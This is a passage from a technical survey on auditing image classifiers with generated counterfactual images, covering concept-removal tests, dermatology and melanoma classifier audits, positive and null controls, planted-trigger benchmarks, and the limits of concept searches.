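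OCCAM stores all its measurements in a graph, which a language model uses to write a summary for each class. In one example, removing "parrot" or "plumage" caused very large drops, and removing "beak" or "eye" caused very small ones. The summary suggested that the classifier does not primarily use the beak or the eye. This doesn't follow, because a macaw without a beak still has its bright feathers, and either feature might be enough by itself.

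### Concepts that can replace each other

A waterbird classifier might give a picture a score of 0.9 if it contains water or reeds and 0.2 otherwise, like the OR models in the tests of SAIA. The auditor starts with a picture of a duck among reeds on a lake.

| Edit | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | – |
| Remove the water | 0.9 | 0 |
| Remove the reeds | 0.9 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0.2 | 0.7 |

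Water and reeds are redundant in this picture. An auditor who removes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the entire difference. If the classifier required both for the high score, removing either one would lower the score by 0.7, and so would removing both. The effects of removing each concept alone therefore cannot be added to get the effect of removing both.

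Kazimi and colleagues report that changing only a woman's lip colour or only her eye makeup barely affected a real age classifier, but changing both shifted its output much further towards "young". DiffEx could still miss water and reeds in the example above, because it discards attributes whose influence is below the threshold before it tries combinations, and each of these has zero influence on its own.

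Russo and colleagues tested CLIP and SigLIP by removing the three concepts that most influenced each classifier. They removed the weakest of the three first, then the two weakest, then all three. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 69% to 23%, 11% and 7%, while SigLIP's fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14%. The researchers suggest that SigLIP spreads its evidence over more of the image. That is plausible, but the edits differed between classifiers because each lost its own top three concepts.

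Testing every combination soon takes many queries, since ten concepts have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total. An auditor can use fewer by removing each concept separately, then removing all ten and restoring each one separately. This takes 22 queries, including the original picture and the one with all ten removed. Restoring either water or reeds to the stripped picture raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, so the test finds both. The test could still fail if the score also depends on a bird being present and the auditor has removed the bird, so the main object should stay in the picture throughout.

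### Shuffling a concept across a dataset

Another way to add a concept where it was missing is to shuffle it among images. Statisticians have long done this with tables of data, shuffling one column while leaving the others unchanged and measuring how much a model's accuracy falls. DEPICT (Jabbour et al., 2024) applies the idea to images. It starts with images whose captions record the relevant concepts, shuffles one concept among the captions, and uses a diffusion model to generate new images from them. It measures the concept's importance by how much the classifier's performance falls compared with unshuffled data.

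The classifier that responds to water or reeds could be tested on pictures generated from 100 captions. Fifty captions describe waterbirds with both water and reeds, and fifty describe landbirds with neither. If a score above 0.5 counts as "waterbird", the classifier labels all 100 pictures correctly. Shuffling the water among the captions adds it to about 25 of the landbird pictures, which now score 0.9 and get the wrong label. The waterbirds that lose their water still have reeds, so their scores stay the same. Accuracy falls to about 75%, whereas removing water from the original pictures would not have changed any scores.

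Accuracy depends only on labels, so the shuffle can also work with a service that returns no scores. It needs the correct label for each image, and it tests only concepts that the captions mention.

The diffusion model draws complete pictures, so many details change along with the water. This matters less over a large set if the other changes are random, but a generator that makes every beach sunny would skew the results of this test too. Shuffling can also produce captions such as "a penguin in a desert", which the generator may not draw believably.

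### Which methods need gradients?

Several of these papers describe the classifier as a black box, but their methods would not work through an ordinary commercial service. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say their method needs the gradient of each class probability. Tran and colleagues include the classifier's output in the VAE's training objective, and training on such an objective usually involves passing gradients back through the classifier.

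| Method | What changes the image | Needed from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Latent factors of a VAE | Scores and gradients |
| Tran and colleagues | Switches in a VAE | Scores and, in practice, gradients |
| StylEx | Style coordinates of a GAN | Scores, activations and, in practice, gradients |
| DiffEx | Text instructions to a diffusion model | Scores |
| OCCAM | Segmentation and inpainting | Scores |
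| DEPICT | Shuffled captions | Labels or scores |
| DiG-IN | Noise and text inputs of a diffusion model | Gradients |

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) passes the classifier's gradient back through every denoising step of a diffusion model and adjusts both the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt. Using the gradient lets it produce images for which nobody has written a prompt. Augustin and colleagues argue that finding a prompt that describes an unknown failure is as hard as finding the failure itself.

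In one experiment, Augustin and colleagues searched for images that CLIP, but not another network, assigned to a class with high confidence. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon" and a bar in outer space as "space bar". They then retrieved real images with short text queries such as "an image of a waffle" and found the same errors. So a query-based search could in principle have found these errors if a language model had proposed the right words.

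DiG-IN also edits existing images, but Augustin and colleagues set different requirements for a counterfactual. The classifier must assign the edited image to a chosen class, the image must look realistic, and it should differ from the original as little as possible. Because the class is chosen in advance, the auditor learns from what changed in the image rather than from a higher score, and someone has to identify and name that change.

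### Dermatologists read the changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, gave this task to dermatologists. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. The preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes them:

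- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a classifier from an influential academic paper that reported "dermatologist-level" performance
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier, a later version of which received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition

DeGrave and colleagues worked with the models' weights, so this was not a black-box audit. They could not include some prominent systems because the developers declined to share their weights. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. The collections were ordinary photographs and close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

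The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph, which had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. DeGrave and colleagues changed an existing training method so that the generator altered an attribute only if this moved the classifier's output in the desired direction. They discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the threshold or that had visible flaws.

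Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without information that could bias them. For each pair, they first said which image looked more like a melanoma, then listed the attributes that differed.

Some of the differences were signs that dermatologists themselves use, such as darker pigmentation or several colours within the lesion. Others had nothing to do with the lesion, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The dermatologists also recorded differences in hair and in brown spots on the surrounding skin. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on the one test collection known not to overlap with any of their training data.

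An auditor who can only query the classifier can also use a generator to redraw a photograph twice, once with the concept and once without, and subtract the classifier's scores for the two versions. If the generator slightly blurs everything it draws, comparing the original photograph with an edited version would mix the effect of the blur with the effect of the concept. Both generated versions are blurred, so most of the blur's effect cancels out.

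The audit does not measure the effect of each attribute separately. A "malignant" version might have darker pigment, pinker skin and more brown spots, so the frequency of brown spots across such pairs is weak evidence of how much they contribute to the score. Measuring their contribution would require further edits that change only the spots. An outside auditor could make those edits with an existing image editor and query the classifier, using the dermatologists' findings as a list of concepts to test.

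### An expert panel at Google

Lang and colleagues used StylEx for a similar purpose on eight prediction tasks, with external photographs of the eye, retinal images and chest X-rays. Some tasks had well-known visual signs, but doctors do not normally use these images for others, such as predicting from a retinal image whether someone is a smoker. The panel consisted of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist for each type of image.

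StylEx recovered several familiar signs. The cataract classifier responded to spokes of clouding in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to an enlarged heart. StylEx also found that thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and more eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel therefore suspected that the classifier was using makeup as an indirect sign of age and sex.

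Lang and colleagues stress that they did not design the method to assess causality. Adding eyeliner to a photograph can still show that eyeliner changes the classifier's output, provided that the edit meets the three conditions, but it cannot show why eyeliner and low haemoglobin go together in patients.

The panel's answers to the second question often relied on knowing how the data had been collected. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers the sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. An outside auditor could have measured the ring's effect through queries but would have been unlikely to find this explanation.

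Sometimes the experts could see that an image had changed but could not describe or explain the change. The method also works best on standardised images and has difficulty with varied backgrounds, poses and distances.

Researchers can misreport the direction of even a simple change. Lang and colleagues write in their results that overexposed, darker X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal, but in their abstract they attribute the same effect to underexposure. Anyone who can query the classifier could check which is right by darkening and lightening a few X-rays and comparing the scores.

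## How can an auditor tell whether the audit itself works?

An auditor can test an audit by running it on classifiers for which the correct findings are already known. With a commercial classifier, the auditor has no such reference for checking a finding that eyeliner or a crosswalk changes the score. A positive control is a classifier built to rely on a known concept, such as water, and a good audit should identify that concept. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so its training data contain no relation between images and classes, and a good audit of it should report little or nothing.

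Each kind of control detects a fault that the other misses. An audit that reported water for every classifier would pass a positive control for water but fail on the null classifiers. An audit that never reported anything would do the reverse.

In a well-known null test from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis marked parts of its brain as responding to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists methods that similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Some of these explanations disappear after a statistical correction. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, and only a comparison with random networks can reveal the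 problem.

Passing a null test is also not enough, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows with features extracted from language models. Each feature was labelled using the words on which it was most active, and this labelling test rejected all 16 null features. But when the researchers removed the features that had passed, only 45% specifically affected the predictions described by their labels, compared with 0.5% of control features. The paper therefore recommends three rates: the share of nulls a test accepts, the share of known positives it accepts, and the share of accepted findings that an independent test confirms.

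### A diffusion model with seven settings

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried an audit on both kinds of control in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their audit uses a diffusion model that generates 128-by-128-pixel images of skin lesions. The model has seven settings, each between 0 and 1, for the structures on a checklist that dermatologists use: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has partly faded).

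The training images came from ISIC 2020, a public collection of 33,126 skin images without labels for these concepts. A separate network, here called label model A, estimated the labels after learning the concepts from Derm7pt, a smaller collection that experts had labelled.

The audit of one setting works as follows:

1. The researchers start from the seven concept values of a real lesion and fix the random noise from which the diffusion model begins.
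2. They raise one setting from 0 to 1 in steps and leave the other six unchanged. The model draws a picture at each step.
3. The classifier scores every picture, and they express the score as a logit. For a probability $p$, the logit is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
4. They average the change in the logit between the first and last pictures over 64 such series.

A rise of 3.12 in the logit would raise a melanoma probability from 5% to 54%. An outside auditor can calculate logits from the probabilities a service returns, unless the service rounds them heavily.

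Rahman and colleagues repeated the procedure from four starting points. Two used the concept values of real benign lesions and real melanomas. The other two were artificial prototypes with extreme values, and the researchers used 32 series for each prototype.

Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first prototype images fell outside the colour range that covers 99% of real images. Rahman and colleagues traced this to the average colour of the starting noise, and correcting it reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The correction matters because changing only the colour moved the melanoma logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

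Label model B, a second network trained on the same expert-labelled images, measured what each setting changed in the pictures. The settings for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures each raised their own concept more than any other setting did, from all four starting points.

A setting can meet this criterion and still change another feature more. The pigmentation setting raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, more than any other setting did, but it also raised streaks by 3.2 and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this setting could be responding to any of the three, or to something that label model B does not measure.

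### Why one setting changes several concepts

Some of these side effects probably come from the training data. If pigmentation and veil often occur together in real lesions, the diffusion model learns to generate them together.

A common technique called classifier-free guidance then strengthens whatever the model has learned. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the concept values $c$ and one without them. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two by a factor $s$:

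$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Rahman and colleagues used $s = 3.5$, so the first steps for two pictures that start from the same noise differ by $3.5\,[\epsilon(c_1) - \epsilon(c_0)]$. This difference includes both the intended change and the side effects.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. Ordinary guidance also strengthens attributes an edit should leave alone, because it applies one factor to all of them. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, a classifier's AUROC for the other attributes changed by 10.7 percentage points. With separate factors for the edited attribute and the others, that change fell to 0.6 points, while the AUROC for sex still rose by 7.6. This remedy needs a generator with a separate input for each attribute, so an auditor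 who edits images through a text instruction can't use it.

An auditor can at least measure the side effects. *CASL* (2026) divides the change in the target attribute by the average change in all other attributes. For the pigmentation setting, the changes in veil and streaks alone bring the average over the other six concepts to at least $(7.2 + 3.2)/6 \approx 1.7$, so the ratio is at most about 1.8. It would be sensible to report the largest side effect next to the ratio, because this ratio sounds acceptable even though one side effect was more than twice the intended change.

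Another check is to measure the edited concept again in the finished picture. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit one component of an image's representation at a time. They count an edit only if the classifier changes its label and the component has moved in the intended direction. One of their positive controls was a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats and had been deliberately made to rely on water jets.

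A simplified copy of this classifier predicted 309 label changes for a component that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed the check. For the water jet, the copy predicted 444 changes. The real classifier changed its label in 109 of these cases, and 92 passed the full check, which ranked the water jet first. The check filters out edits that failed, but an edit can still pass if it also changes several other things.

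### The control that failed

Before the first run, Rahman and colleagues added a rule for judging the melanoma audit to their code. They had built two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. For each, they trained a network to distinguish the quarter of the training images with the highest labels for the concept from the quarter with the lowest. They also trained one null classifier on shuffled melanoma labels.

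The rule required that, for each positive control, the setting for its own concept have the largest positive and statistically significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. For the null classifier, every setting's effect had to stay below a quarter of the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers.

The null classifier met this condition, and the pigmentation control passed from all four starting points. The veil control failed from all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule.

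The control was at fault because blue-whitish veil is rare. Only 41 of the 33,126 images have a veil label of 0.5 or more, so the "high" quarter consisted mostly of lesions without a veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12 in the opposite direction in pigment network. A network trained to separate them would mainly learn the vascular and pigment differences. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation settings each raised the network's logit by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by 1.2, so the audit may well have described this control correctly.

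A second possible cause is that the veil setting is one of the three that did not raise their own concept more than the other settings did, so even a perfect veil control might have failed. Rahman and colleagues built their later controls only for the four better settings, so they have no evidence that the audit can find reliance on veil, streaks, or dots and globules.

### Matched controls

The new controls used pairs of images. For each image with a high label for a concept such as pigment network, Rahman and colleagues looked for an image with a low label for that concept, the same melanoma diagnosis, and labels as similar as possible for the other six concepts. In the pairs for the four concepts, the target label differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations, and no other label differed by more than 0.158.

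They trained four controls per concept, three with ResNet-50 and one with ViT-B/16. The audit found the right concept in all 16 controls. But the labels for training both the controls and the diffusion model came from label model A. If A mislabeled dark hairs as pigment network, for example, the diffusion model would generate dark hairs, the control would detect them, and the audit would still pass this test.

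The researchers therefore used label model B to choose the pairs for the second round. The audit passed all 12 controls that they could build. For regression structures, they found only 37 pairs, below the minimum of 50 they had set, so they counted the concept as not passed. The table also shows results on the first set of controls for TCAV, which uses activations and gradients.

| Concept | Audit, labels from A | Audit, labels from B | TCAV, labels from A |
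|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Vascular structures | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Regression structures | 4 of 4 | Too few pairs | 3 of 4 |

The second round reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because both label models were trained on the same Derm7pt images and may make the same mistakes. On a separate collection of images, label model B barely distinguished atypical pigment networks from typical ones (AUROC 0.58), although it recognised streaks, veil and regression structures well (0.84 to 0.92).

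The 12 successes are also weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be, because the four controls for each concept share their training pairs and differ only in architecture or random seed. Rahman and colleagues therefore count each concept as one test. That gives three successes out of three, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

The researchers also designed the matched controls after seeing the first audit fail. They fixed each new rule before the run that tested it and printed a digital fingerprint of the later rules, but they registered none of them with an outside body. As they note, a fingerprint identifies a text but doesn't prove when it was written. Changing the controls was reasonable because the veil control was clearly defective, but a new test by another group would be stronger evidence.

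Finally, an auditor may know what a matched control was trained to detect without knowing how it does so. A network trained to separate high from low pigmentation might only measure how dark the lesion is. The pigmentation setting also darkens the lesion, so the audit would pass whether the network measured pigmentation or only darkness.

### Why TCAV gave scores of exactly 0 or 1

TCAV found the target in 11 of the 16 matched controls. Part of the reason for its weak results is the architecture of the networks. After the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, another standard image network, only two operations remain. The network averages the activations over all positions in the image, then takes a weighted sum. If $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average for image $x$ and $w$ is the list of weights, the logit is

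$$z(x) = w \cdot \bar{a}(x) + \text{constant}$$

The gradient of $z$ with respect to $\bar{a}$ is $w$ for every image, so its dot product with the concept vector $v$ is always $w \cdot v$. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this product is positive, so it can only be 0 or 1 and does not depend on which images the analyst tests.

This can explain at most one of the five controls that TCAV missed, because the other four were the ViT-B/16 controls, and the argument does not apply to that architecture. The comparison with the audit is also uneven, since TCAV had a different pass rule and Rahman and colleagues did not run it on the controls from label model B. A standard software version of TCAV with default settings found the target in none of the three matched controls they tried, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

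TCAV passed the defective veil control, but only because its example pictures came from the same veil labels as the control's training groups. Both therefore contained the same accidental differences in vascular structures and pigment network. This means a method can pass a flawed control because its own example pictures have the same flaw.

### Eighteen classifiers with nothing to find

In the first run, the single null classifier's largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. This comparison is misleading because the null classifier gave nearly the same answer to every image. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. After dividing each effect by this spread, the null classifier's largest effect was 47% of the typical effect in the melanoma classifiers, above the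 limit of 25%.

Rahman and colleagues then trained 17 more null classifiers, each on a different shuffle of the labels. Only 11 of the 18 would have met the original condition, so the first result depended partly on which shuffle they used. The original significance test also indicated a positive effect in about 65 of the 504 combinations of null classifier, setting and starting point (13%).

The auditor tests whether a classifier's logit moves consistently over many series of pictures. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes its logit from the image, so if that logit depends slightly on darkness, darkening 64 lesions will move it in the same direction almost every time. These null classifiers do rely on something that the setting changes. Comparing a classifier with them shows how large a response to expect from a network that has learned nothing about melanoma.

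The ranking of the effects was not reliable either. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 null classifiers. Four of them would even have passed as positive controls for pigmentation, and one as a control for pigment network. Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a standardised margin for each classifier:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{j \ne \text{target}} \Delta_j}{\sigma}$$

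Here $\Delta_j$ is the effect of setting $j$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. For three of the pigmentation controls, the logits rose by only 0.3 to 0.9, but they also varied little on real images, so dividing by $\sigma$ gave margins of 0.63 to 0.99.

Across both sets of labels, all eight pigment network controls had higher margins than any null classifier. So did all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls. The controls for regression structures had margins close to zero (−0.06 to 0.04), so their earlier result of 4 of 4 is weak evidence.

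For pigmentation, the ranking rule accepts all eight positive controls and 4 of 18 null classifiers (22%). Requiring a margin above the largest null value reduces these counts to seven and zero. But this threshold comes from the same 18 null classifiers, so none of them could pass, and Rahman and colleagues introduced the margin only after seeing the results. New null classifiers would give a fairer estimate of the false-positive rate.

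### What the audit found in melanoma classifiers

Raising the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by an average of 3.12, and in all six trained on HAM10000, another collection of skin images, by an average of 4.01. Regression structures had a clearly positive effect in only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers, although they at first looked almost as important as pigmentation.

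The table gives the average effects in logits, with the standardised effects (divided by $\sigma$) in the last two columns. The ISIC 2020 figures are for the six classifiers from the first run.

| Setting | ISIC 2020 | HAM10000 | ISIC 2020, standardised | 95th percentile of null classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +4.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | +0.53 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
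| Vascular structures | +0.29 | −1.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The pigmentation effect was about four times the null classifiers' average of 0.23, but their 95th percentile was 0.88, so at least one of them responded nearly as strongly as the audited classifier. With 18 null classifiers, the comparison cannot reach the usual significance level of 5%. If the audited classifier were no different from the null classifiers, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 19th, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/19 \approx 0.053$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same formula, $1/(B+1)$ for $B$ null runs, and notes that 20 runs are enough to get below 0.05.

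The effect also comes from everything the setting changes, including its side effects. Rahman and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the effect among the changes that label model B and a colour measurement had recorded. Pigmentation contributed 0.38 to 1.38 logits, colour 0.38 to 1.40 and veil only 0.09 to 0.50. But these changes explained just 10% to 29% of the variation in the logits, so most of what changed the classifiers' outputs remains unidentified.

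Side effects can also hide a classifier's reliance on a feature. The vascular setting barely changed the outputs of the ISIC 2020 classifiers. According to the same analysis, the vascular change itself raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but other changes caused by the setting lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77.

A simpler method predicts a classifier's logit on real images from the concepts that label model B finds in them. It also identified the target in all 16 matched controls, but it disagreed with the audit on the melanoma classifiers, ranking vascular structures first and giving regression structures a negative effect. Correlation between concepts causes this kind of method to make errors on ordinary data, and matching removes most of that correlation, so the controls could not have revealed the problem. Positive controls need to resemble the audited classifier in the ways that could make the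 method fail.

The generated images are another limitation. The ISIC 2020 classifiers separated melanomas from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.870 to 0.913 on real images, but only 0.629 to 0.677 on generated ones. At 128 by 128 pixels, fine structures may be missing or distorted, so the audit shows how the classifiers respond to generated images and only indirectly how they respond to real lesions. The test of the HAM10000 classifiers used the same generator, so it does not show whether the finding depends on the generator.

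### Which steps an outside auditor could repeat

The audit itself needs only scores, but some of the evidence for its conclusions required much more.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Raising each setting and measuring the effect | Scores for 10,304 generated images |
| Standardising the effects | Scores for 969 real images |
| Building matched controls and null classifiers | Labelled images and the means to train networks, but nothing from the audited classifier |
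| TCAV | Activations and gradients |
| Repeating the finding in retrained melanoma classifiers | The training data and training procedure |

The third row is encouraging for an outside auditor, who can train controls without the developer's help. However, Rahman and colleagues could give their null classifiers the same architectures and training images as the melanoma classifiers. An auditor of a commercial service would have to guess both, and a null classifier with a different architecture may respond differently to the same pictures.

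### Planted triggers

Researchers had already used known answers to test tools for image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. A trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong label. Four were small patches pasted into the picture, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were everyday objects that occur naturally in photographs.

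They then tested nine tools that synthesise images to reveal what a network responds to, seven from earlier work and two new. For each trigger, participants saw a tool's images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Each tool had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000.

The best single tool led participants to the right answer 49% of the time. Showing the images from all nine tools together worked slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools helped people recognise the styles.

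People found the styles harder to recognise than the natural objects, even though the styles changed the network's label in 82% to 100% of cases and the natural objects in only 31% to 43%. The strength of a trigger therefore does not explain which ones people found. Styles were probably harder to recognise because a style is spread over the whole image and is hard to describe.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an existing picture. Even when the pictures contained the trigger, most of these tools hardly did better than a simple edge detector.

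*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. One entry beat the 49% record with an image generator fine-tuned to produce patches that cause the wrong label. The contest also included four secret triggers, all natural objects, which contestants could use any means to find. Two of the five entries named all four, and the five together made 15 correct guesses out of 20. The entries still failed to reveal style triggers.

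One of the two successful entries compared the altered network with an ordinary one and kept the concepts that mattered only to the altered one. The ordinary network served a similar purpose to a null classifier, since it showed which responses any network trained on ImageNet would have.

These results come from tools that mostly use gradients, so they do not show how well a black-box search would do. SAIA's benchmark of 130 detectors later tested black-box search with an agent that works with scores. Planted triggers also tend to be learned unusually strongly, as Casper and colleagues point out, so they may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. A concept search also has to name a concept unprompted, which is harder than choosing from eight options.

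### A protocol for testing an audit

An auditor with black-box access could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the first query, write down the concepts, the pass rule and the planned number of controls, and deposit the document with someone outside the project.
2. Measure every edit with a tool that played no part in making it. Report the change in the intended concept and the largest change in any other, and drop the concepts whose edits fail.
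3. Build positive controls from matched pairs, and check with a second source of labels that the pairs differ only in the target. Include some weak reliances, and some controls whose training data contain correlated concepts.
4. Train at least 20 null classifiers, in several architectures if that of the audited classifier is unknown. Even if the audit reports nothing for any of the 20, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.
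5. Run the identical audit on the controls, the null classifiers and the commercial service. Whoever interprets the results, whether a person or a language model, should not know which is which.
6. Divide the effects by the spread of each classifier's logits on the same real images, and compare the service with the null classifiers.
7. Test the findings that remain on real photographs or with a different image editor, and report how many hold up.
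8. Publish the failed and untestable controls, and make claims only about concepts that passed. In the melanoma study, the audit passed with both sets of labels for three of the seven.

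## Which features does a search miss?

Positive controls show whether an audit can detect a classifier's reliance on the concepts it tests, but the search has to include a concept before the audit can test it. If a waterbird classifier relies on reeds and no picture in the search contains reeds, the audit will miss this, however well it did on its controls.

### Three events behind a discovery

A search finds a reliance only if the language model proposes the concept, the generator draws it and the classifier's output visibly changes. The probability of a discovery is therefore a product:

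$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{proposed}) \times P(\text{drawn} \mid \text{proposed}) \times P(\text{visible} \mid \text{proposed and drawn})$$

If these probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the search finds the reliance with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. It misses the reliance about three times out of four, although every step works at least half the time. Perfectly informative output would raise the probability of finding it only to 0.30, while perfect proposals would raise it to 0.48.

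Running the same search again may not help much. If the runs were independent, five of them would find the reliance with a probability of $1 - 0.76^5 \approx 0.75$. But a probability of 0.5 for the first step can mean either that the language model proposes reeds in half of the runs, or that it proposes the same half of all relevant concepts in every run and never the other half. If all three steps give the same results in every run, five runs find exactly what the first run found. If only the proposals vary from run to run, the probability after five runs is $0.48 \times (1 - 0.5^5) \approx 0.47$, and more runs can't raise it above 0.48.

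These numbers are invented, and the reported results for UNBOX and SAIA don't include separate rates for the three steps. Still, the example suggests that an auditor with time for a second search should change the language model or the generator rather than only the random seed.

### Features without a name

Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX does badly on the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet pictures of howler monkeys have dense foliage in the background, with subtle combinations of texture and shape. A language model can write "foliage" and a generator can draw some, but no phrase specifies this particular texture. If the classifier responds to that texture, the score hardly changes whichever words the search tries. The advice to the language model then follows random fluctuations in the score, and the prompt changes back and forth without settling.

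Carnemolla and colleagues give no numbers for this case. They also don't show that the classifier uses the foliage, although heatmaps like those they made for other classes could have provided some evidence. The example therefore illustrates a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Layout can be as hard to describe as texture. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, in which Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues presented PromptAttack, notes that the method's text prompts may not reach groups of images that share a geometric layout. It suggests giving the generator a layout directly, and later work on subgroups, such as *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), has moved towards such control. The PromptAttack paper also suggests textual inversion, which distils a visual concept from example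 pictures into a new "word" for the generator, but this only helps an auditor who already has pictures of the unnamed feature.

### Concepts the language model does not propose

A language model tends to propose concepts that often appear with the class in text. This works well when a duck classifier relies on water, but less well when a classifier relies on something unexpected. For example, SAIA's descriptions predicted scores less well when the planted preference reversed the usual gender or age association.

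The best evidence that searches fail to propose some features comes from audits of image generators. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared the output of TIBET, a tool that lists possible biases from the text prompt before any image exists, with concepts that experts found by exploring generated images. For the two groups of prompts in the comparison, TIBET covered only 50% of the experts' concepts. The comparison was small and involved generators rather than classifiers, but the language model in the first step of a concept search also has to propose concepts without seeing images.

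Proposals can also start from pictures. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) show a multimodal model pairs of images and ask which attributes differ within each pair. They also ask separately about the main object, the background and the whole image, because earlier methods mostly listed properties of the object, such as its colour. An auditor could do the same by pairing high-scoring pictures with low-scoring ones. The differences would include features that nobody would have guessed from the class name, but only if those features occur in the pictures.

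Auditors can also get ideas from the known failures of similar models. Chen and colleagues compared the attribute combinations on which different models did worst. For four object detectors, the worst 10% of combinations overlapped by 86% on average. For three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%, so a list from one classifier would leave out most of the worst cases for another.

### Pictures the generator cannot draw

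In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues tested a dog classifier with pictures generated from 1,032 prompts, such as a rear view of a black dog in the desert. They discarded every picture that CLIP scored as a better match for another prompt than for its own. For some prompts, they had to generate hundreds of pictures to keep 50. Some of the pictures they kept still showed the wrong viewpoint. If the prompt specifies a rear view and the generator produces a side view, a classifier that fails on rear views will appear to handle them well.

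Whether an audit works can depend on the image generator. Metzen and colleagues planted errors in a CLIP-based classifier that distinguished cars from trucks. Each version of the classifier tended to misclassify cars with one combination of colour, background and body type, such as red vans in a forest. They generated pictures of all 100 combinations and ranked the combinations by how badly the classifier did on them. The planted combination ranked much higher with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with pictures from two later versions of the generator. They attribute this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 following prompts more faithfully. Image quality mattered less, as pictures made with only five denoising steps looked considerably worse but still gave good rankings.

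A generator may never draw certain things. Metzen and colleagues warn that if it can't produce pictures of a marginalised group, the audit can't discover that the classifier fails on them. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches systematically for errors of text-to-image models. An auditor could use the results of such a search to list the concepts the generator fails to draw as untested, which is more accurate than reporting that they had no effect.

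### Combinations of attributes

A list of 50 attributes, each either present or absent, contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Le Coz and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on one graphics processor to generate 50 usable pictures of one combination. At that speed, generating 50 pictures of every triple would take about 163 days and would test only combinations in which all three attributes are present.

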